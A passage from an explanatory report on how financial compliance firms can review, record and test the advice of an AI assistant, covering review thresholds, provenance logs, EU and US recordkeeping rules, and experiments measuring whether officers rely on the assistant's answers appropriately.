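Review by stakes applies the decision rule directly. With an error rate of 3 per cent and the other figures unchanged, the officer would check any answer whose failure could cost more than about €3,333. That cost is hard to estimate in advance. A question about the wording of a standard letter can look trivial, but an error matters much more if the firm sends the letter to every client. It would be unwise to let the assistant alone decide which questions are important, because it may misjudge the stakes for the same reason that it gets the answer wrong.

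Random sampling mainly shows how often the assistant is wrong and whether it is getting worse. If a firm reviews 50 of its 1,000 answers each month and the error rate is 3 per cent, there is about one chance in five that the sample contains no wrong answers. About nine times in ten, the sample will miss an error that affects two of the 1,000 answers.

A second automated checker can make human review worthwhile again by concentrating the errors. Suppose it flags 70 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones, in a set of 1,000 with a 3 per cent error rate. The human catch rate is still 60 per cent and the loss €2,000:

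| | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | Value of a human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 118 | 21 | 17.8% | €214 |
| Not flagged | 882 | 9 | 1.0% | €12 |

A human check still costs €60, so the officer should check the flagged answers and leave the rest unchecked. These figures assume that the officer judges flagged answers as well as any others, but the tests on citations showed that checkers vary a lot.

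Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype for checking summaries of witness testimony. A model lists the facts in the transcript, marks each one as present, partly present or missing in the summary, and checks the citations. In one example, the summary values a life insurance policy at $10 million, but the cited lines mention only the amount, so the prototype marks the citation as insufficient. The lawyer makes all the edits. The paper presents no test with lawyers, so it is unclear whether the prototype would help them find more errors. The summaries and the checks come from two models in the Claude family, which may miss the same things, and the prototype can't mark a fact as missing if its list omits it.

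Wording can affect a checker too. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that AI judges could reach different verdicts when the same rule was phrased differently, for instance as a condition or as an exception. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes using a deterministic program as the checker, so that nothing that fails its test reaches the user. This would remove the inconsistency, but someone must first translate the law and the facts into a form the program can process, which carries the same risks as in the rule engines discussed earlier.

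The assistant can act automatically, subject to reversal, on internal steps that are easy to undo, such as assigning each rule change to a department that can send it back. The potential loss is the damage done before someone reverses an action, plus the damage from errors that nobody reverses, which can be large. Clients have a reason to complain when the firm wrongly refuses them, but they have no way of knowing that a disclosure they should have received is missing, so the firm should not rely on complaints to find errors of that kind.

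A firm can't apply the decision rule at first because it doesn't yet know its error rates or catch rates. It is safer to start with full review, count the errors for each type of question, and then move the reliable, low-stakes types to sampling or an automated checker. Some sampling should continue after that, since the vendor may change the model. The list of duties for the new fund should stay under full review, because the firm rarely needs such a list and a missing duty could affect every client who buys the fund.

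## Recording advice so that someone else can reconstruct it

Suppose the officer checks the list of duties for the new fund, corrects it and sends it to the product team. Two years later, a supervisor asks how the firm decided which clients had to receive a disclosure document. The officer may have left by then, so whoever replies will need a record of what the officer asked, what the assistant retrieved and answered, and what the officer checked and decided. This record is different from an explanation, which gives the reasons.

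A complete log may contain every message and passage without showing why the officer rejected part of the answer. A system can also explain its reasoning without keeping a record. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a system that scores a text's legal compliance from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.80 or less, the system writes a report for non-specialists on the relevant law and the reasoning behind the score. But it stores nothing about past cases. Even its request for human review is only printed and returned to the calling program.

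### What the record should contain

| Item | Why someone may need it later |
|---|---|
| The question, uploaded files and earlier messages | A remark such as "I think the exemption applies" can change the answer |
| The retrieved passages, with versions and dates | The link may now lead to an amended rule |
| The model version, instructions and search settings | If one answer was wrong, the firm can find others that the same setup produced |
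| The answer as shown, plus any answers the officer discarded | An officer may have asked repeatedly until a convenient answer appeared |
| The checks, with times | An approval looks the same whether or not anyone opened the sources |
| The decision, who made it and the text they sent | The final text may differ from the assistant's answer |
| The reason for following or overriding the advice | No other item supplies it |

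The logs that come with an AI product may not cover all this. *Putting AI on the record* (Cline, 2026) says they leave out edited prompts, regenerated answers and attachments, and cannot prove that a supervisor reviewed the advice. Cline wrote the article for Smarsh, which sells archiving software and so benefits from this claim. But a firm can test the claim by trying to reproduce one real exchange in full, a method the article suggests.

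### Why asking again is not enough

If a professional keeps only the question and puts it to the assistant again when a supervisor asks, the new answer may differ from the original, even if nothing about the system has changed. This is because the program usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model gives. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token.

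Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault used a low temperature (0.2) and scored the same compliant text five times, getting 0.95 three times and 0.88 twice. The text passed every time, but with a pass mark of 0.90 it would have failed twice. They repeated the scoring for only three texts, all clear cases, so their results are little evidence of how much borderline scores vary. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most likely token, but answers from a hosted model can still vary because tiny rounding differences on the provider's servers can change which token is most likely.

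The model that produced the advice may also no longer be available. During the same project, the provider withdrew the first model the team used, and the team switched to another by changing one configuration value. A firm that did the same without logging the change could not tell which model had produced an old answer.

Documents also change. The National Law Review reports that the AI Omnibus took effect three days after its publication. An officer who asked about the AI Act's high-risk duties on 20 July 2026 and again on 30 July should have received different answers, both correct. The record therefore needs a copy of each passage, or a reference to an archived version that nobody can alter.

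Rerunning a question can show whether the assistant makes the same mistake today, but even an identical answer does not prove what the officer saw two years ago.

### A short record in W3C PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a general model for provenance called PROV in 2013. Its basic parts are entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing in a particular state, such as version 4 of a document. An activity takes place over time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity or entity, so the term is broader here than in "AI agent".

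This invented record covers one question about the fund. Each row is an activity.

| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, 3 November 2026, 10:02 | Fund description, version 4 | **Question:** "Must we give the disclosure document to retail clients who reply to our newsletter?" | Officer |
| Search, 10:02 | Question; rulebook index of 1 November | **Passage:** rule 12 with exception 12(b), in force since 1 January 2026 | Search program, version 2.3 |
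| Write, 10:03 | Question; passage | **Answer:** "No. They act on their own initiative, so exception 12(b) applies." | Language model, with its version and settings |
| Check, 10:10 to 10:25 | Answer; passage; regulator's guidance on rule 12 | **File note** | Officer |
| Decide, 10:30 | Answer; file note | **Decision:** "Yes, they must receive it", sent to the product team | Officer, on behalf of the firm |

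Someone who has never met the officer can work backwards from the decision and see that the officer overrode the assistant after reading guidance that the search had not returned. The firm can also check whether the guidance is missing from the index and fix it if so.

PROV also has relations between entities, such as "was derived from". A firm should use that one carefully, because the log can show that the program gave the passage to the model but not that the answer was based on the passage. PROV has no relation that means "because", so the officer's reason has to be in the text of the file note.

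A firm can keep such a table in an ordinary database without adopting the PROV format. The format is most useful when the firm has to combine logs from several products.

### Assistants that take several steps

*GenAI*, guidance from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, warns that complicated multi-step tasks can make an AI agent's results hard to trace. The compliance system described above is fairly simple, but a text that fails its first scoring still triggers 5 to 11 model calls. The system rewrites the text up to three times, scores it again, writes a label that names its sources, and writes the report. If no rewrite passes, it also drafts the note to a human reviewer.

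The finished label could mislead a reader, because the system searches for the sources listed on it after scoring the text. When scoring, the model is given the same general summary of three passages for every text. The times of the search and the scoring would show that the search came later.

The system also has a bug. It decides whether to call in a human using the last score before the final rewrite, so it can send a reviewer a text whose final version would pass. A reviewer who sees only that version may not understand why it was sent, but can find the cause if given every version and its score.

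For an assistant of this kind, a firm should log the following at each step:

- **Model call:** the full input, the model version, the settings and the output.
- **Search:** the query, the collection and its date, the passages found and the ones the program dropped.
- **Tool call:** the tool and its version, the values sent to it, and the result or error message.
- **Handover:** who or what passed on the task, with which instructions and permissions.
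- **Human approval:** who approved, what they saw and when.
- **Action:** what changed, and how to undo it.

Every entry also needs a time, a case number and a reference to the step that triggered it.

Handovers and approvals are easy to leave out of the record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. For example, a compliance officer might assume that a second automated checker had verified the citations when it had only checked that the links opened.

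### What the law requires firms to keep

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they do not cover the officer's assistant. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. Like Articles 13 and 14, Article 12 does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

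Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article contains no such list for credit-scoring systems, so a lender could probably comply without logging why an employee accepted a score.

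*Article 19* (activeMind.legal) requires providers to keep these logs, and paragraph 6 of *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the same of deployers, in both cases only for logs under their control. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would be too short for our officer, whose decision affects clients for as long as the firm sells the fund.

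US rules for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, apply regardless of the technology used. Rule 17a-4(b)(4) requires these firms to keep all communications sent and received, including internal ones, that relate to the firm's "business as such". According to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, this phrase has been in the rule since 1961 without a definition. The law firm also reports that regulators have imposed over $1.1 billion in penalties since 2022 on firms that failed to keep business messages sent through unapproved channels. Saurack (2026) notes in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* that firms must keep most business records for at least three years.

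Cline reports that South Africa's Financial Advisory and Intermediary Services Act requires firms to keep records of advice for at least five years. A sales director at Smarsh argues that these records include any exchange with a language model that helped shape a recommendation. This is a vendor's reading of the law, though a cautious firm might well adopt it.

### Are prompts and drafts records?

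In *AI Prompts and Responses*, Diamond and Sheridan imagine a compliance officer at a US broker-dealer who drafts a supervisory procedure with a personal ChatGPT account. The firm adopts the procedure, which lacks some key elements. FINRA asks who wrote it, and the officer has kept neither the prompts nor the responses. FINRA then alleges that the firm failed to keep records and to supervise the officer.

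It is unclear whether that allegation would succeed. Saurack describes the central disagreement as whether a prompt is more like a search query, which firms have not historically had to keep, or a message to a colleague, which they must keep. Diamond and Sheridan set out arguments on both sides.

One argument against keeping prompts is that communication takes place between people, whereas a prompt is just a command to software. Another is that drafting a compliance procedure is not part of the firm's "business as such", but this looks weak after *SEC v. Arete*. The defendant argued that some of its text messages, including ones about compliance, fell outside the rule, but the court declined to dismiss the case. It also rejected the argument that the rule is unconstitutionally vague. Choe and Patrone (2026) quote the judge as writing that "as of now, the rules say what they say". The decision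 does not settle who will win.

An officer's prompts are worth keeping because the exchange shows how carefully the officer worked, which an examiner wants to know. That doesn't make a prompt a "communication". FINRA already treats chatbot messages to investors as the firm's communications, but this is a weaker argument for keeping prompts because an answer to an officer doesn't leave the firm.

The same question affects drafts. If the assistant's output is a communication the firm receives, each discarded draft may be a record. Otherwise, the duty to keep records may start only when the officer sends the finished memo to someone.

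PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reported in August that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) nor FINRA had set retention rules specific to AI. FINRA says only that monitoring "may include" storing prompts and outputs and tracking model versions. The SEC could also narrow the underlying recordkeeping rule. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the SEC's agenda for October included a proposal to clarify or remove the "business as such" test.

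Saurack advises firms to treat any AI exchange tied to customer information as a record by default. That seems sensible, because a firm can delete a log later if the law allows it but can't recreate one it never kept.

### Privacy, privilege and volume

Keeping everything also creates problems. The GDPR requires firms to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and to keep it no longer than necessary. The exchanges a client is most likely to dispute often contain the most information about that client. Firms also have to protect any logs they keep. Under the SEC's amended privacy rule, they must notify customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorised access to customer data, including at a vendor.

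The easiest solution is to keep personal data out of the prompt. The officer can ask about "a retail client who replied to a newsletter" without giving a name, and the record can refer to the client's file by number. If the assistant needs personal details, the firm can restrict access to those entries and set a date for deleting them.

Legal privilege, which lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer from an opponent, may not cover records of AI advice. Diamond and Sheridan cite *United States v. Heppner*, in which a federal court in New York held in February 2026 that documents obtained from a generative AI system were not privileged, even if the user later gave them to a lawyer. This is one ruling, and other courts may disagree. But an officer who suspects that the firm has already broken a rule should talk to its lawyers before describing the problem to an AI assistant,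 because an opponent may be able to obtain the log.

The volume of records can also become a problem. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), a letter from the US securities industry's trade association to the SEC, reports that large firms keep 28 million communications on a typical weekday. In its surveys, 44 per cent of firms had not permanently deleted messages they had decided they did not need.

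The surveys were small and informal, and the association wants narrower rules. The letter also says that large firms keep over a trillion communications a year, but 28 million a day over about 250 weekdays is about 7 billion. The surveys suggest that firms keep more than they need, but they don't show whether anyone reads it. A one-page record like the table above, placed on top of the full log with links to the details, would let a reviewer start with the decision.

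### The officer's own reasons

A firm can require officers to state a reason for each decision, but an officer who does this forty times a day may soon paste "Checked against source, agreed" into every box. If the firm asks for a reason only when an officer overrides the assistant, agreeing becomes easier than disagreeing, which could encourage officers to accept wrong advice.

For important answers, it is probably better to require a reason either way and to ask the officer which passage settled the point and what they left unchecked. A reviewer can compare the replies with the log. If the note relies on guidance that the officer never opened, the reviewer should ask about it. For routine answers, the firm could ask for reasons only in a random sample.

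A stored reasoning trace cannot show why the officer made a decision. Even a perfectly faithful trace would describe only how the model reached its answer, and the officer may have accepted that answer for another reason or without reading the trace. In the fund example, the trace would contain the reasoning for the answer that the officer rejected.

The file note has to give the officer's reasons. For the fund, it could be this short: "The assistant said no, relying on exception 12(b). I disagree because the regulator's guidance treats a reply to marketing as solicited by the firm, so these clients did not act on their own initiative. I have not checked the rules for clients abroad."

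The officer should write the note before sending the decision. A note written after a complaint arrives is a post-hoc explanation too, and a supervisor may reasonably doubt that it gives the reasons the officer had at the time.

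## Testing whether the explanation features work

To find out whether an assistant's links, reasoning summary or confidence figure improve officers' decisions, a firm has to compare decisions made with and without each feature, on questions whose answers it already knows. Even good records of what officers did with the advice aren't enough, because an officer who opened every source might have decided the same way without them.

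### A tax study without a comparison group

In *Understanding Provenance* (2026), 25 domain experts each assessed five AI predictions about tax compliance risk. The display showed the evidence behind each prediction, the weight of each item, the credibility of its source and the remaining uncertainty. The experts' trust averaged 3.38 on a five-point scale. They accepted correct, high-confidence predictions 80 per cent of the time, and borderline or mixed-evidence ones 72 to 80 per cent of the time. The author concludes that this variation demonstrates appropriate reliance.

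If all 25 experts judged every case, 80 per cent is 20 people and 72 per cent is 18, so the difference is only two experts. Caution about a doubtful prediction is also not necessarily appropriate. If the prediction was right, the experts who rejected it made a mistake, and if it was wrong, the much larger group who accepted it did.

Every expert saw the provenance display, so the study can't show what they would have done without it. A comparison group could have seen the same predictions and confidence levels without the evidence. These invented results show how much depends on that group:

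| Comparison group accepts confident predictions | Comparison group accepts doubtful predictions | What the provenance display did |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | Nothing, since experts were already this cautious |
| 80% | 50% | Made experts accept more doubtful predictions |
| 80% | 90% | Made experts more cautious about doubtful predictions |

Even the last result would be good news only if the doubtful predictions were often wrong.

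*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) included a group that saw AI advice without explanations. Among 274 participants, the researchers found no evidence that any of their explanation styles improved reliance. Explanations that contained examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret, but they were associated with more reliance on wrong advice. Without the comparison group, readers could have taken the easier interpretation as evidence that the explanations worked.

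The tax study's author is affiliated with Epalea, which developed the system. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Alege, 2026) describes the underlying method and evaluates it in eight domains, seven of which, including compliance, use synthetic data. Developers can test their own systems fairly, but their involvement gives buyers more reason to ask for a comparison group.

### Why satisfaction, trust and acceptance mislead

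Raees and Papangelis object that two common measures, how often people agree with an AI and how often they switch to its answer, don't account for whether the advice was correct. Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 questions and officers accept 80 of its answers. They may have accepted exactly the 80 right ones, but if they accepted answers at random, about 64 would be right and 16 wrong.

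Satisfaction ratings can be higher even when decisions are worse. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people choosing a car found search with a language model more satisfying than ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate. Reported trust is also an unreliable measure, since the NASA researchers who used PaperTrail trusted the model less but did not edit its drafts significantly more.

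Surveys are still useful for finding out whether officers understand a display or find it too slow.

### A test a firm can run

The firm should decide before the test what result would justify keeping the feature, including how many missed corrections it would tolerate to avoid one accepted error. It can then proceed as follows:

1. Collect past questions with settled answers, such as those that a regulator or outside counsel has since resolved. Two experts write the answer key independently, and split any list of duties into separate judgements. Leave out questions that the participants worked on themselves.
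2. Put each question to the assistant, with the rulebook as it stood at the time. Save the answers with their links, reasoning and confidence figures, and mark them right or wrong.
3. Add answers with known errors.
4. Ask each officer to answer every question without the assistant, and record the answer.
5. Show the officer the assistant's advice, with or without the feature under test, and record the final answer. Chance decides which version the officer sees, and nobody sees the same question in both.
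6. Calculate RAIR and RSR separately for each version. Log the time spent and the sources opened.

The test needs to record what officers answer before they see the assistant's advice, because an officer who ends up right may have been right all along. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded this first answer. But answering first also changes how people use advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who made their own prediction first relied on the AI at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at telling when to follow it. Test results may therefore differ from performance in daily work, where officers usually read the assistant's answer first. The comparison between versions is more reliable, because officers answer first in both.

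Officers should not learn the right answers until the test is over, because feedback during the test would train them to expect the test's error rate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant. Those who learned the right answer after each conversation then followed a consistently right assistant 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, participants followed the right assistant 38 per cent of the time and the wrong one 48 per cent. This result also suggests that officers who never learn how past answers turned out may not adjust to a poor assistant, so the firm should go through the errors with them after the test.

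The logs help explain the scores. If RSR rises and officers open more sources, they are probably checking more. If RSR rises but RAIR falls and officers open no more sources, the feature may just have made them warier of the AI's advice. The time each check takes also matters, because a small gain may not justify doubling it.

### How many questions the test needs

The 95 per cent margin of error for a share *p*, measured on *n* independent cases, is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when *p* is 0.5. To estimate RSR to within 10 percentage points, a firm therefore needs

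*n* = 0.25 × (1.96/0.10)² ≈ 96 cases.

Only cases where the officer was right and the assistant was wrong count towards RSR. If the assistant errs on 8 per cent of questions and officers are right on 70 per cent of those, only 5.6 per cent of questions qualify. Getting 96 cases would then take about 1,700 ordinary questions for each version of the display. Few firms could test that many, so most have to plant errors.

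Planting too many creates the opposite problem, because RAIR needs cases where the assistant is right. The table assumes that officers are wrong on 25 per cent of the questions the assistant gets right, and shows how many answers each version needs for 96 usable cases:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Answers needed for RSR | Answers needed for RAIR |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (no planted errors) | 1,714 | 417 |
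| 25% | 549 | 512 |
| 50% | 274 | 768 |

With these assumptions, the best share is about a quarter. Twenty officers would each answer about 55 questions, half in each version. At ten minutes a question, each officer would need roughly nine hours.

This gives a reasonable estimate of each RSR but an imprecise comparison between them. With 96 cases in each version, the firm has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 20 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take nearly 400 cases in each. A small firm might settle for 30 cases and a margin of error of 18 points, which would reveal only a very large effect.

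The formula also treats every case as independent, but answers to the same question tend to be similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people judged used-car prices, and their accuracy varied a lot between cars but hardly at all between participants. If this holds for compliance, a firm learns more by planting many different errors than by showing the same few to more officers.

### What planted errors distort

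People seem to catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer remained rare, rising from about 0.3 to 1 per cent of cases, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

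The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, which may have contributed to the difference. But laboratory experiments have also found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites one in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites similar evidence that people monitoring automated systems detected more failures when the system was less reliable.

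These figures do not apply to compliance, because finding a tumour in an image differs from finding a missing exemption in a paragraph. Still, a firm should assume that officers will catch fewer errors in daily work than in the test.

Seeing errors can also make people less willing to take good advice. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. They offered 27 cents on average after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Officers who notice many planted errors may likewise reject more correct answers than they normally would, which would lower RAIR.

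Overall accuracy in the test is misleading for the simpler reason that the test contains a higher share of wrong advice than real use. Suppose a feature raises RAIR by 20 points and lowers RSR by 20 points. In a test where a quarter of the advice is wrong, the two effects nearly cancel. At the real error rate of 8 per cent, the same feature would raise accuracy by about 3.5 points. The firm should therefore recalculate accuracy with the real error rate, allowing for the fact that the real RSR may also be lower than in the test.

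The best errors to plant are ones the assistant has made. If there are too few, the firm can imitate them, for instance by deleting an exemption or substituting a repealed provision. Many airports use a similar method, projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn that unrealistic images could make the method less effective. A compliance officer could similarly learn to spot a planted citation by its odd formatting, without noticing that it fails to support the answer.

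It is harder to decide whether to tell officers about the planted errors. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the researchers told readers that about half the cases were malignant, to avoid distorting their judgement of what counts as suspicious. But in a compliance test, telling officers that a quarter of the answers are wrong would put them all on alert. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that the test includes some planted errors, but not how many.

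### An overall gain with fewer corrections

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows why a firm needs separate figures for right and wrong advice. Its 240 participants had experience of buying or assessing used cars but were not professionals. They judged whether asking prices were reasonable. All saw a verdict from GPT-5.1 based on each car's photographs and specifications together. Half also saw one verdict based on the photographs alone and another based on the specifications alone.

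| | Combined verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 41.9% | 35.8% |

The AI was right about three-quarters of the cars, so the gain in the first row outweighed the loss in the second. Overall accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A firm that looked only at this figure might consider the separate verdicts harmless, perhaps slightly useful, and keep them, even though people corrected fewer errors with them. If the AI had been right less than about 55 per cent of the time, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy.

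The effect came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed, where showing them cut the correction rate for wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. A compliance assistant could create the same impression by reporting that its searches of the rulebook and of the regulator's guidance "both support" an answer, even though a single model had read both and made the same mistake each time.

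The study did not record what participants thought before they saw the advice, so the figures in the second row are not RSR. Some of those who overrode wrong advice may have been wrong at first themselves. The fall in corrections was also exploratory and only just significant (p = 0.04), so it gives a firm reason to test its own display.

### Separating two kinds of loss

RAIR and RSR score each decision by its outcome. Guo and colleagues object that this confuses bad luck with bad judgement. If an assistant is right 95 per cent of the time on a type of question and nothing in a particular answer looks wrong, following it is sensible, even if that answer turns out to be wrong.

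They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. They call the two parts of the shortfall mentioned earlier reliance loss (following the AI too often or too rarely) and discrimination loss (following it in the wrong cases).

The invented example from the beginning, with its 100 yes-or-no questions, illustrates this. The officer and the assistant disagreed on 42 questions, and the assistant was right on 30 of them. An officer who always chose the right answer when they disagreed would score 92. With bare advice, the officer switched to the assistant's answer 15 times and scored 71. Switching on the best 15 questions would have given 77. With the explanation, the officer switched 33 times and scored 77, when the best 33 switches would have given 89.

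| | Bare advice | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible score | 92 | 92 |
| Best score with this number of switches | 77 | 89 |
| Actual score | 71 | 77 |
| Reliance loss | 15 | 3 |
| Discrimination loss | 6 | 12 |

The explanation brought the number of switches much closer to the ideal 30, but officers did not get better at choosing when to switch. Of the 33 switches, 24 were to right answers and nine to wrong ones, which is almost exactly what random choices would produce. The firm could probably have achieved the same result by telling officers that the assistant is usually right when they disagree with it.

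Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier LSAT experiment in which explanations had failed to help. They found that reliance loss was small and that most of the shortfall came from following the AI in the wrong cases. General warnings about overreliance, which the original researchers suspected was the problem, would therefore have done little good. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. A firm can check for this before a full test by counting how often its officers are right when the assistant is wrong.

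The method is limited to cases where the person chooses between their own answer and the AI's, but an officer may combine the two lists of duties into a third. The ideal is also hard to estimate when every case is different. The score of 92 depends on someone being able to recognise every error, which is too optimistic, so the true discrimination loss is probably smaller than the table shows. Most firms would do better to start with RAIR and RSR, then use this analysis to decide what to fix.

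### Testing after deployment

A firm can keep testing during daily work by planting a few questions with known answers, much as Evans and colleagues planted cases in radiologists' normal work. The radiologists had all agreed to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case while working. This method works if questions reach officers through a shared queue. The firm should plant complete invented cases and never alter the answer to a real question. The program must also stop an officer's reply to a planted question before it reaches the product team.

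If the firm asked officers for a first answer only on planted questions, they could tell which questions were planted. The firm can instead ask for a first answer on a random sample of all questions, or count how many planted errors officers catch, which is a looser measure than RSR.

Planting errors slowly keeps conditions realistic but delays results. With two planted errors a week and officers right on 70 per cent of them, it would take more than a year to collect 96 such cases. That is too slow for comparing two displays, but it may be enough to reveal a sharp drop in the number of errors caught. When the vendor changes the model, the firm should first rerun the saved questions to see whether the assistant now makes different errors. If it does, the earlier results may no longer apply, and officers need to retake the test with the new errors.
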